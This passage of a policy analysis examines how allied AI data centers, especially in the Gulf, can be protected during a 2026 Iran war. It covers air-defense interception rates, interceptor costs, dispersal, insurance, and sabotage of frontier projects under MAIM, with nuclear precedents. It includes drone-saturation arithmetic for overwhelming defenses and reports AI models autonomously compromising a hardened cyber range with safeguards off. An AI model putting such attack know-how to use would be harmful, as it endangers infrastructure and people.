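China has also not usually fought over attacks on its people and property abroad. When American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three people, it protested, suspended some talks and eventually accepted compensation. After militants killed Chinese workers in Pakistan, it pressed the Pakistani government to guard them better. A country hosting an Alibaba data center should probably expect a similar response if the center were attacked. China could offer diplomatic support, a veto in the UN Security Council, weapons sales and help with rebuilding, but there is little reason to expect it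 to go to war.

Chinese ownership may instead lower the chance of attack by China's friends. RUSI describes the presence of Alibaba and other Chinese companies in the Gulf as smaller than that of American companies but growing, and Iran left their sites alone in 2026. Iran sells most of its oil to China and had good reason not to offend it. This protection doesn't depend on a promise by Beijing to fight, but it wouldn't extend to attacks by China's enemies or by countries that care little about its trade.

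## How well can allied data centers be defended, and at what cost?

Besides relying on treaties and promises, allies can protect their data centers by denial, using air defenses, thick concrete, spare sites and secure networks. The UAE's defenses have faced a harder test than those of any other Gulf host. In the first two days of the war, the UAE shot down more than nine in ten of the Iranian missiles and drones it detected, but drones still hit two Amazon data centers there.

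### What the UAE shot down

The UAE detected 165 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles and 541 drones in those two days, though many reports said it intercepted them all. According to the Ministry of Defence's breakdown in Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 165 ballistic, two cruise missiles, 541 drones* (2026), air defenses destroyed 152 of the ballistic missiles, both cruise missiles and 506 of the drones. The other 13 ballistic missiles fell into the sea. The other 35 drones came down inside the country and caused damage, as did debris from successful interceptions. Three people died.

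The interception rate for drones was therefore about 94 percent. This is the government's own figure, and it may not include the drones that hit Amazon, because Aletihad published it less than an hour after something struck the first Amazon site. The attacks continued for weeks, and by May 4 the ministry said its forces had engaged 549 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,260 drones, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defence systems engage 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles* (2026). An interception rate can't be calculated from this later total, because "engaged" doesn't necessarily mean destroyed.

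A defense that intercepts 94 percent of drones will probably stop a single one, but drones are cheap enough to send in groups. If each drone has a 6.5 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, an attacker needs 35 for a 90 percent chance that at least one does. At the usual estimate of $20,000 to $50,000 each, they would cost $700,000 to $1.75 million. If another layer of defense at the site stopped half of the drones that got past the national defenses, the attacker would need about 70. If the defenses together stopped 99 percent, it would need about 230. A real attacker would need more in each case to hit the site, because some of the drones that got through in the actual attacks probably missed their targets.

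### Cheap drones against expensive interceptors

Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated what the first two days cost each side, and the politics blog Outside the Beltway reproduces the arithmetic. Grieco priced Iran's ballistic missiles at $1 million to $2 million each and its Shahed drones, which fly a programmed route and explode on impact, at $20,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, Iran spent $177 million to $360 million, of which the 541 drones account for only $11 million to $27 million.

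In total, the UAE spent between five and ten times as much as Iran, according to Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026). Grieco assumed that the UAE's forces fired two interceptors at each ballistic missile in case one missed. At $4 million to $5 million per interceptor, destroying 152 missiles cost $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Grieco put the average cost of destroying a drone at $500,000 to $1.5 million, which adds $253 million to $759 million.

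On drones alone, by Grieco's widely quoted estimate, the UAE spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent. That range understates the uncertainty because it pairs the low estimate of Emirati spending with the low estimate of Iranian spending, and the high with the high. Dividing the UAE's lowest bill by Iran's highest gives about 9 to 1, and the opposite pairing gives 70 to 1. The price of the drone is also uncertain. Phenomenal World (2026) cites a British analyst who examined the parts of a captured Shahed and estimated that it cost closer to $80,000. At that price the ratio falls to between 6 and 18 to 1, which still favors Iran.

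The ratio of interceptor cost to drone cost is a poor guide to whether an interceptor was worth firing. At $30,000 a chip, the 72 chips in a standard AI cabinet are worth over $2 million, so a $1 million interceptor that saves one cabinet costs less than half the loss it prevents. A drone that starts a fire could ruin many cabinets.

Supply is the greater problem. In March 2026, CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put the American stock of interceptors for Patriot, the main US air defense system, at about 2,000. The Army expected only 172 more that fiscal year. If the UAE had fired two Patriot interceptors at each of those 152 missiles, it would have used 304 in two days, though the real number was probably lower because it also has other systems. ORF Middle East reports that each Patriot interceptor can take more than two years to build.

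By April, the US military had used nearly half of its Patriot interceptors and more than half of its THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles at high altitude, according to an analysis cited by War on the Rocks. It had also moved interceptors out of South Korea to defend Gulf hosts, which left South Korea with less protection. In the first days of the war, a Western official and a former American official told Middle East Eye that Washington was "stonewalling" some Gulf requests for more interceptors. A host that relies on American interceptors therefore depends on the United States for its defense as well as its chips.

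Cheaper weapons would ease the shortage. The small interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Shaheds cost $2,000 to $4,000 each, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026). The American Coyote costs about $125,000 a shot (Arab News, *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?*). The newest Patriot interceptor costs about $5.3 million, and the US Army has asked industry for one under $1 million (Trevithick 2026, *‘Cheap’ Patriot Interceptor Costing Under $1 Million Now Being Sought By Army*). The table shows, for each weapon, the cost of firing one at each of the 506 drones that the UAE destroyed.

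| Interceptor | Price per shot | Cost of 506 shots | Multiple of Iran's spending on drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–$4,000 | $1–2 million | Less than 0.2 |
| Coyote | About $125,000 | $63 million | 2 to 6 |
| The Army's proposed cheaper Patriot interceptor | Under $1 million | Up to $506 million | Up to 19 to 47 |
| Newest Patriot interceptor | About $5.3 million | $2.7 billion | 100 to 250 |

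One shot per drone is optimistic. Ukrainian officials report a success rate above 60 percent for their interceptor drones. At 60 percent, destroying 506 Shaheds would take about 840 interceptor drones, which would cost at most $3.4 million, not counting radars, crews and training. Ukraine's defense ministry reported deliveries of nearly 950 a day in December 2025. At the same success rate, one day's deliveries could destroy about 570 Shaheds, slightly more than the UAE detected in two days. Supply on this scale is the best reason to think that allies can defend data centers against drones at a bearable price.

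Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told senators in May that the United States had already "flipped the cost curve" by attacking Iran with cheap drones and forcing it to use more expensive weapons (Washington Examiner's *US has ‘flipped the cost curve’ in countering Iranian drones* (2026)). This helps American attackers but does not make interception cheaper. Cooper also said that Iran's drones now include jet-powered models with advanced sensors. These cost Iran more but are probably harder to shoot down.

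### Finding drones and choosing what to fire

Defenders have to detect and identify a drone before they can fire at it. Low-flying drones are hard to detect because the curve of the Earth hides them from radars on the ground. A radar on a ten-meter mast cannot detect a drone flying at 100 meters until it is about 50 kilometers away, about 15 minutes before it arrives. Radar planes can look down from higher up, and Australia's E-7 Wedgetails strengthened detection over the UAE in early March, according to Tel Aviv University.

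Air defenses can endanger friendly aircraft. In the first week of the war, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters after mistaking them for hostile aircraft. CSIS attributes the mistake to the difficulty of tracking aircraft in crowded skies.

Forces then have several ways to stop the drone. Jamming the satellite signals it steers by can push it off course at almost no cost per drone. But the drone still comes down somewhere, and the jamming can disrupt nearby aircraft and phones. Some newer drones also resist jamming. CSIS describes wreckage in the UAE that seems to come from a Russian-made version with jam-resistant navigation.

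Helicopters can also shoot down drones. Tim Ripley, the editor of Defence Eye, explains in The National's *Apache, Merlin, Wildcats* (2026) that an Apache can carry 38 guided rockets and fly alongside a Shahed, which usually can't dodge. A fighter jet is much faster than the drone, so it may have to circle back if it misses. Methods like using helicopters were probably cheaper than missiles, so Grieco's average cost per drone may be too high if the UAE used them often.

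AI can help detect drones by combining data from radars, cameras and microphones, and by distinguishing drones from birds and friendly aircraft. CSIS adds that AI on board an interceptor drone can recognize a target and keep following it when jamming cuts off the drone's link to its operator or its navigation signal.

AI can also help match interceptors to targets. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten interceptors with ten targets, and the best pairing changes as the targets move. Suppose a defender has one Patriot interceptor and three interceptor drones, and three Shaheds are arriving just ahead of a ballistic missile. A crew that fires the Patriot at the first thing it sees has nothing left that can stop the missile. Software that identifies all four incoming weapons can assign the drones to the Shaheds and save the Patriot for the missile. Iran has made this choice harder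 on purpose. ORF Middle East describes mixed salvos in which Shaheds clutter the radar and draw fire before ballistic missiles arrive.

AI's contribution to the results is uncertain because Ukraine's 60 percent success rate reflects the operators, radars and drones as well as any AI. Better software cannot make up for a lack of interceptors.

### Who would defend a private site?

In the Gulf, the host country's armed forces fire most of the defensive weapons. The UAE has THAAD and Patriot batteries from the United States, a medium-range South Korean system, a version of an Israeli system, and shorter-range weapons from several European countries. The UAE government decides where to put them.

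The United States connects these national defenses. In January 2026 it opened a joint air defense cell at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, where participating countries can share warnings and coordinate their responses (CENTCOM, *U.S., Regional Partners Open New Air Defense Operations Cell in Qatar*, 2026). Most of the cell's staff come from partner countries, according to Cooper's written statement to the Senate, *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (2026). US Army air defenders also work inside partners' Patriot units, where they pass on warnings and help keep two batteries from wasting missiles on the same target.

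Cooper reported that this network intercepted over 6,000 attack drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles during the campaign. Soliman counted about 400 weapons that got through, which would make the interception rate around 95 percent, although the two counts may not cover the same countries.

These American teams help defeat the attack, so they are closer to the forces that Reiter and Poast recommend than to a tripwire. But the network is a military practice, not a treaty, so Washington could withdraw the teams. Cooper described the intercepted weapons as aimed at American forces, Israel and Arab partners. A private data center benefits from the network only if a partner's defenses cover it.

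The network has not stopped every attack. Cooper judged in May that Iran could no longer project power across the region. Two months later, Iran apparently hit Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. In October, Cooper again praised the region's air defense "umbrella", days after a deadly Houthi attack on a Saudi airport, according to *US and regional allies shielded by ‘world's largest air-defence umbrella’* (Al Mahmoud and Harisi, 2026).

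Companies can do less because most governments do not let them jam radio signals or shoot down aircraft. Amazon's data centers have fences, guards and backup power, but Atalan points out in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that their physical security mainly keeps out intruders and was never meant to withstand drones. An operator can still install cameras and radars, strengthen its buildings and share what it detects with the host country's air force. It could also pay for a military air defense unit to guard the site, but that unit would be a lawful target even if the data center beside it were purely civilian.

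### Behind bases, cities and water plants

When interceptors are scarce, governments have to decide what to defend first. A Patriot battery can protect an area only a few tens of kilometers across from ballistic missiles, and the Gulf states have much more than data centers to protect. Semafor warned early in the war that attacks on desalination or power plants could make the region effectively uninhabitable. Governments do not publish their priorities, but they probably rank commercial data centers below these plants, cities and military bases. Customers of a destroyed data center lose money, services and perhaps data, while a city without drinking water has to evacuate within days.

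Defenders sometimes hold fire to save interceptors, as Israel often does when missiles are headed for open areas. No government would treat a $30 billion campus as open ground, but it might accept some risk to an empty server hall to save a Patriot interceptor for a crowded district.

Atalan wants Gulf governments to classify AI campuses, cloud regions, and the cables and power systems that serve them as critical infrastructure, and to treat them more like ports, airports and energy terminals. This would bring security standards, emergency plans and probably higher priority for air defense. It would not add interceptors, so giving data centers higher priority would leave other sites with less protection.

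A data center's location can affect its protection more than its official status does. The Straits Times reports that, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The site may benefit from defenses meant for the base. But Iran attacked the base during the war, and a missile that misses it could land on the campus. Even a high priority for defense doesn't guarantee safety. The opening attacks reportedly hit parts of the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain.

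Cheap interceptor drones would make the queue for Patriots less important, because a data center could use its own drones against Shaheds. It would still have to compete for protection against ballistic missiles, which small interceptor drones cannot stop.

### Spreading out and digging in

The reported redesign of the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus would reduce the damage from weapons that get through defenses. Sources told Reuters in September that the first gigawatt would still be built at the original site, with extra protection from air attack, and that the rest would probably be spread across several sites around the country, some of them underground. Officials were also considering storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains in the north and northeast.

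The plan would build defenses into the sites, including drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Other likely changes include blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect cost and schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

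Dispersal lowers a rival's gain from any one strike. A missile that knocks out the power supply of a single 5-gigawatt campus could stop all 5 gigawatts, but only half a gigawatt if the same capacity is spread evenly over ten sites. A rival can still hit several sites at once, as Iran did when it struck two of Amazon's three UAE zones, so a handful of sites is not enough. Ten sites also need ten sets of short-range defenses. One Patriot battery could cover several sites only if they were close together, which would make them easier to attack at once.

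Dispersal suits inference better than training, because chips training one large model must keep exchanging results. If those chips were spread across sites, a rival could cut the long cables connecting them. Atalan therefore includes protected fiber routes among the necessary defenses.

Building underground protects the chips, but their cooling equipment and power lines still have to be on the surface or connect to it. A gigawatt of computing produces a gigawatt of heat to remove, so mountain halls are more practical for small, sensitive systems than for an entire AI campus. Putting military data in these halls would also separate it from commercial computing, as Moffet and Travers think the law requires.

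Cheaper measures may protect more for the money. War on the Rocks argues for fences and other simple barriers against drones. Atalan recommends stronger fire suppression and hardened power and cooling systems. The strikes on Amazon's data centers support Atalan's advice, since they broke power supplies and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

Atalan also suggests that Gulf states back one another up, so that Saudi or Qatari data centers could take over if those in the UAE failed. That would help after an accident or an attack on one country, but in 2026 Iran attacked every Gulf state. Backups in India, Singapore or Europe, which Atalan also proposes, would be safer. Within a couple of weeks, Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts of capacity, which suggests that customers agree.

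### Defending the networks

Air defenses don't stop hackers. The basic precautions against hacking are to keep the systems that run cooling and power off the internet, limit access to them to a few people, and fix known flaws quickly. An operator can also slow the theft of model weights by limiting how much data may leave the network. At a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, copying 5 terabytes of weights would take 100 days, which would give the operator time to notice.

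AI has made cyberattacks much cheaper. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks. This one was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, but both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 per run, so an attacker could pay for about 120 runs for the price of one $20,000 drone.

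The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, whereas a well-run data center has staff watching for intruders. Still, progress has been fast. No model beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the harder one.

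A defender can run the same models on its own network and repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. A test costs a few hundred dollars, so any data center could afford one every day. The defender has to find and fix as many flaws as it can because an attacker needs only one, and repairs can take weeks if they interrupt service. An ally without the strongest models cannot test itself against the attack it may face.

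Companies have decided who gets AI cyber capabilities first. In the spring, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for public release, to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to over 40 other organizations. The UK AI Security Institute also had access. Anthropic offered the European Union access later, after talks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). OpenAI offered its cyber model to the European Commission and to verified defenders. Most other governments had no access as of early June, and later that month Washington restricted foreign access to frontier models.

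Chatham House says that hosting AI infrastructure is only weakly linked to cyber defense, and warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to its best models in a crisis. Abu Dhabi may therefore host thousands of the chips that run such a model without being able to use it to defend them. Chatham House recommends that middle powers share information about threats, set up cross-border rapid response teams, and bargain together as customers of AI companies. These measures would help allies respond to attacks, but would not make up for lacking access to the models.

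In July, CENTCOM (2026) announced that the United States and the UAE are creating Task Force Talon Synapse, a team of about 20 American and Emirati specialists in AI, data and cybersecurity based in Abu Dhabi. Their work includes using AI to protect critical infrastructure, which may or may not include the AI campus. DefenseScoop (2026) reported at the time that the two sides still had to sign a memorandum of understanding. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, so a team of 20 could develop tools and pass on warnings but could not watch every important network in the country.

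### The price of protection

War makes data centers more expensive even if nothing hits them. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so an operator in the Gulf needs separate war insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that its price rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Insurers also reduced how much they would cover.

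In the financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built, the UAE ranks first of the ten countries if there is no war, just ahead of the United States. The table lists the assumptions behind their two war scenarios.

| Assumption or result | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10 percent | 20 percent |
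| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
| Return compared with the United States | 1.7 percent lower | 7.8 percent lower |

In the prolonged war, the UAE falls to sixth place. In a separate calculation, a delay of a year and a half alone lowers it only to fourth, so insurance and construction costs account for much of the drop.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these estimates highly uncertain, and the insurance assumption may be too low. A 1 percent premium on Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project, would be $300 million a year. If the quoted price of $5 million per $100 million insured is a yearly rate and were to last, insuring the whole project would cost $1.5 billion a year. But that price dates from the outbreak of the war, and some other measures of risk had stabilized by June. The fighting resumed in July and had not ended by December, which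 is closer to the prolonged scenario than the short one.

Physical protection looks affordable by comparison. If computing equipment makes up 80 percent of Stargate UAE's capital cost, raising all other costs by 20 percent would add $1.2 billion, or 4 percent of the total. Stronger walls and extra cooling are therefore worth considering as long as they don't delay construction by many months, a risk that is greater for tunnels than for concrete.

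Defenses could also pay for themselves if insurers charged less to cover defended data centers. If good local defenses halved a 1 percent premium on Stargate UAE, the operator would save $150 million a year, enough to buy at least 37,000 interceptor drones at Ukrainian prices. The same money would buy only about 28 of the newest Patriot interceptors, so the host government and its patron would still need to provide ballistic missile defense.

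## Would the United States protect an ally's own frontier AI project?

Treaties and air defenses protect an ally's territory and the buildings on it, but a rival, or Washington itself, might still want an ally's own frontier project stopped. No ally has such a project yet, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons programs. That evidence suggests the United States would defend a project if the ally shared the results with it. If the ally kept the results to itself or competed with American companies, Washington would more likely defend the ally's territory while pressing it to give up the project.

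### Why a rival might sabotage a frontier project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that rivals would attack such a project. Hendrycks runs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state might reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

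The first state to build superintelligent AI might use it to invent weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces, for example by locating their submarines or shooting down their missiles. If it lost control of the AI instead, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would threaten rivals' survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to try to stop the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already exists between the leading AI powers.

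Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. Spying comes first, followed by covert sabotage, such as hackers or insiders spoiling a training run. A state could then openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant, bomb the data center, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong without any interference, so a victim might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure.

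They also doubt that a state could protect its project. Missiles can reach data centers above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to spies and hackers.

### Can rivals see what they are supposed to stop?

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other's AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether they can. Spies can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. Progress could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to notice in time, and spying could cause a crisis, especially if it helped the spying country catch up.

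A government that misread the evidence might see a country stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was racing to build advanced AI, and sabotage its work. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. Allies' labs add to the difficulty. The essay counts those in European countries, such as Mistral in France, among the labs that Chinese intelligence would have to watch.

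Another objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), points out that a nuclear strike is a distinct event, while AI capability grows gradually. A country could add a few chips and slightly enlarge its training runs each month without giving its rivals an obvious moment to intervene.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors would be a usable red line. They cite projections that superintelligence would arrive months or years after that point, which would leave time to act. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the power grid could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

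This answers the worry about red lines better than the worry about observation. A vague threat can make a rival cautious, but the government making it still has to find out what the rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. The danger of a mistaken attack remains until such inspections exist.

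Delaney estimates a 25 percent chance that MAIM will delay AI development by six months or more. The figure combines a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then carry out attacks serious enough to cause such a delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These probabilities are one researcher's judgments. Delaney notes that the same logic applies to any pair of rivals.

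Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race to AGI would let a country completely dominate the losers. If they are right, rivals have less reason to risk a war to stop another country from winning.

### What MAIM would mean for an ally

Hendrycks and colleagues mention allies only in passing, for example as countries to alert about suspicious chip shipments, and do not discuss whether a patron would defend an ally's project. But they expect rivals to disable any project they see as an unacceptable risk, and nothing in their reasoning exempts a French or Canadian one. They classify even a "CERN for AI", an international project modeled on the European physics laboratory, as a variant of the strategy of seeking a monopoly.

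An ally's project would at first be too far behind the American ones to be worth attacking, because destroying it would not stop the American companies that worried China more. China's incentive to attack would grow if the project caught up, or if China thought the project was passing its results directly to the US government.

In the earlier example, a chance of an American response above 10 percent deterred a rival that would gain 10 from an attack. A rival that feared domination might value stopping a frontier project at 60, and the same response would deter it only if it thought the chance was above 60 percent. An American promise that protects an ordinary data center might therefore fail to protect a frontier project in the same building.

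MAIM also gives Washington a reason not to protect the project. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest AI sites, and they compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that both remained vulnerable. If Washington accepted that reasoning, it would hesitate to put Patriot batteries around an ally's frontier cluster.

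The United States might even join those who wanted an ally's project stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja write that "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned" if a state began an intelligence recursion, because they too would suffer if that state lost control. They do not say whether an ally would go as far as sabotage. But a patron with access to the ally's networks, intelligence and chip supply would be better placed than an enemy to sabotage the project.

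### Washington's third option

In the earlier account of the patron's choice, the United States fights for an ally when V + R, the ally's worth plus the damage from breaking a promise, exceeds F, the losses from fighting. Here V can stand for the project's worth to Washington. If a rival threatens the project, Washington can fight and lose F, or stay out and lose V + R. It can also tell the ally to stop the project before anyone attacks. It then loses the project and quarrels with the ally, a loss of P, but breaks no promise.

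Suppose that fighting would cost 50, breaking the promise 20 and the quarrel 10. The table compares three kinds of project.

| The ally's project | Worth to Washington (V) | Cost of staying out (V + R) | Cost of making the ally stop (V + P) | Cost of fighting (F) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares its results with Washington | 60 | 80 | 70 | 50 | Fight |
| Keeps its results for its own use | 15 | 35 | 25 | 50 | Make the ally stop |
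| Competes with American labs | −10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | Make the ally stop |

If Washington receives the finished models and has its own staff at the site, losing the project would set back American AI as well. The United States would then have good reason to threaten a rival to protect the project, and the rival would have good reason to believe the threat. But if the losses from fighting would exceed 70, Washington would do better to ask the ally to stop or to move the work to the United States.

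An ally's independent project is worth less to Washington because American officials couldn't use its models or check how safely the ally was developing them. The United States benefits from a stronger ally, but it would be taking a risk to protect something it didn't control.

Washington may be better off without an allied project that competes with American labs, because the project takes their customers and gives other countries an alternative to American AI. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But under the plan, allies would share in that victory mainly by buying American AI. Washington might therefore want to stop a competing allied project even if no rival state had threatened it.

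These figures apply to an attack that harms only the project, such as hackers ruining a training run. A missile that killed people in Munich or Osaka would be an attack on the ally itself, and both V and R would be far higher. Washington might then fight over a site whose project it had recently opposed. It can tell the ally to stop the project only before an attack, which gives a rival a reason to threaten first and let American officials pressure the ally.

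Some allies are also harder to pressure than others. If the quarrel meant a loss of 60 instead of 10, making the independent ally stop would mean a loss of 75, and staying out would bring the smallest loss, 35. The ally could then continue its project, but without much protection from sabotage.

### How Washington treated other countries' nuclear programs

Britain's nuclear program was the equivalent of a shared AI project. After the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, American and British scientists exchanged weapons designs, and British submarines later carried American missiles. The United States had strong reasons to protect a program that it was helping to run and that supported its own strategy.

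France had an independent nuclear force, and the United States was cool toward it. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called small independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". In the mid-1960s the United States refused to let France's nuclear program import some of the most powerful American computers, and France responded with a national plan to build its own. But the United States also sold France the tanker aircraft that refueled its nuclear bombers.

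American reluctance did not stop France's nuclear program. France depended less on American protection than West Germany did and had strong domestic reasons to continue. Badalassi and Gloriant write that the bomb encouraged a "partially illusory idea of a fully recovered independence". France left NATO's military command but not the treaty, so Article 5 still covered its weapons plants, though the United States never had to decide whether to fight for them.

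West Germany was much easier to pressure. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studies its nuclear ambitions from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that a patron may have to threaten to abandon an ally to keep it from building nuclear weapons, in addition to promising to defend it, which a common theory treats as sufficient. In one such warning, described in the policy journal *American Affairs*, American officials told Bonn that the United States might have to cut its role in European security drastically unless it solved its own balance-of-payments problem, which the cost of keeping troops in Germany made worse.

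The pressure caused lasting resentment. Franz Josef Strauss, a former defense minister, called the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons, a "new Versailles of cosmic dimensions". Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared it to the wartime Morgenthau Plan to strip Germany of its industry. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969.

While West Germany was still resisting the treaty, the Soviet Union claimed that old clauses in the UN Charter gave it a right to intervene there against a revival of militarism. In September 1968 the State Department rejected the claim and warned that an attack would bring an immediate NATO response. The United States was thus protecting West Germany from the Soviet Union while pressing it to renounce nuclear weapons. The table predicts the same combination for an ally with an independent frontier AI project.

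South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew an army division from the country. In 1975 and 1976 American officials threatened to withhold help with civilian nuclear power and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. Seoul canceled its order for a French plant that could have extracted plutonium.

Taiwan shut down similar work under American pressure in the late 1970s but secretly resumed some of it in the 1980s, after Washington had ended its defense treaty with the island. In January 1988 a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor. Taiwan's return to the work suggests that pressure is less effective when the patron has weakened its promise of protection.

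These cases are good evidence that the United States can push dependent allies to stop their programs, but weaker evidence on whether it would defend one, because no rival attacked any of these programs. China's program came closer to being attacked. Washington considered disabling it in the early 1960s, and in July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against it or accept American action. The Soviet Union was then China's formal ally and had helped start the program. Khrushchev showed no interest, although he had already withdrawn Soviet help and the two countries were quarreling openly.

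In August 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. The United States had no diplomatic relations with China and disliked its nuclear program. But President Nixon had already told advisers that it would be against American interests for the Soviet Union to crush China. On September 5, Elliot Richardson, the State Department's second-ranking official, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a massive breach of the peace.

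The Soviet Union did not strike, but the American statement may not have been decisive, because Moscow had other reasons for caution, including the risk of a long war with China. Still, Washington declined to approve an attack on a program it had once considered attacking itself, because the attack would have strengthened its main rival. An ally's AI project might get the same kind of protection. American officials who wanted the ally to stop the project might still oppose Chinese sabotage, especially if China could also steal the project's work.

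A country that helps build another country's program will not necessarily fight to defend it. In June 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, killing a French engineer. France condemned the attack but did not retaliate. The case is less relevant to NATO allies or Japan, because France had no treaty duty to defend Iraq, while the United States has defense treaties with them.

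Washington could probably stop an ally's AI project more easily than a nuclear program, because the ally would need a constant supply of chips designed by American companies. But Washington would have less to offer in return. A nuclear guarantee gave an ally much of what it wanted from its own bomb. The closest equivalent for AI would be guaranteed access to the best American models, and the restrictions of June 2026 showed allies how quickly they could lose it.

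### Who would defend a joint allied project?

Several analysts have proposed that allies pool their money and talent. Who would defend the resulting project depends mainly on where its computers are and whether the United States takes part.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, leading companies, and democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth. It would be modeled on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies shared the costs but the United States kept the lead. Belfield's main reason is expense, since the largest training runs may need a 5-gigawatt data center by 2030, with tens of millions of chips and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

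The partnership's computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. This settles the question of defense, because an attack on the project would be an attack on American soil. In exchange, the allies would give up most control over the project. Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions after notifying or consulting the allies, who could object or withdraw.

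Belfield suggests that if the partnership did well, chip makers could eventually sell their best products only to it for a time, and the remaining national projects could join it. In effect, an ally with its own project would be asked to end it. The ally would keep access to the results, though, whereas West Germany got no such access in return for giving up the bomb.

Belfield argues that a joint project would also frighten rivals less, since it would be hard to persuade many governments and companies to join a secret first strike. But he expects the project to have a clear lead over every competitor, and MAIM predicts that rivals will attack a project with such a lead. Openness would help only if the partnership shared enough evidence about its training runs to convince China that it was not seeking dominance.

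*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together without the United States. These are countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little of either to compete alone. The paper estimates that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Members would share a few core facilities and contribute money, machines or staff, as European countries do at CERN.

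The partnership would start far behind. Abecassis and colleagues cite an October 2025 count of AI clusters in which the United States had about 1.08 million H100-equivalents and the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. They argue that the partnership would not need to match American spending if it pursued new algorithms and concentrated on reliable models for governments and industry. It would still depend on American-designed chips at first.

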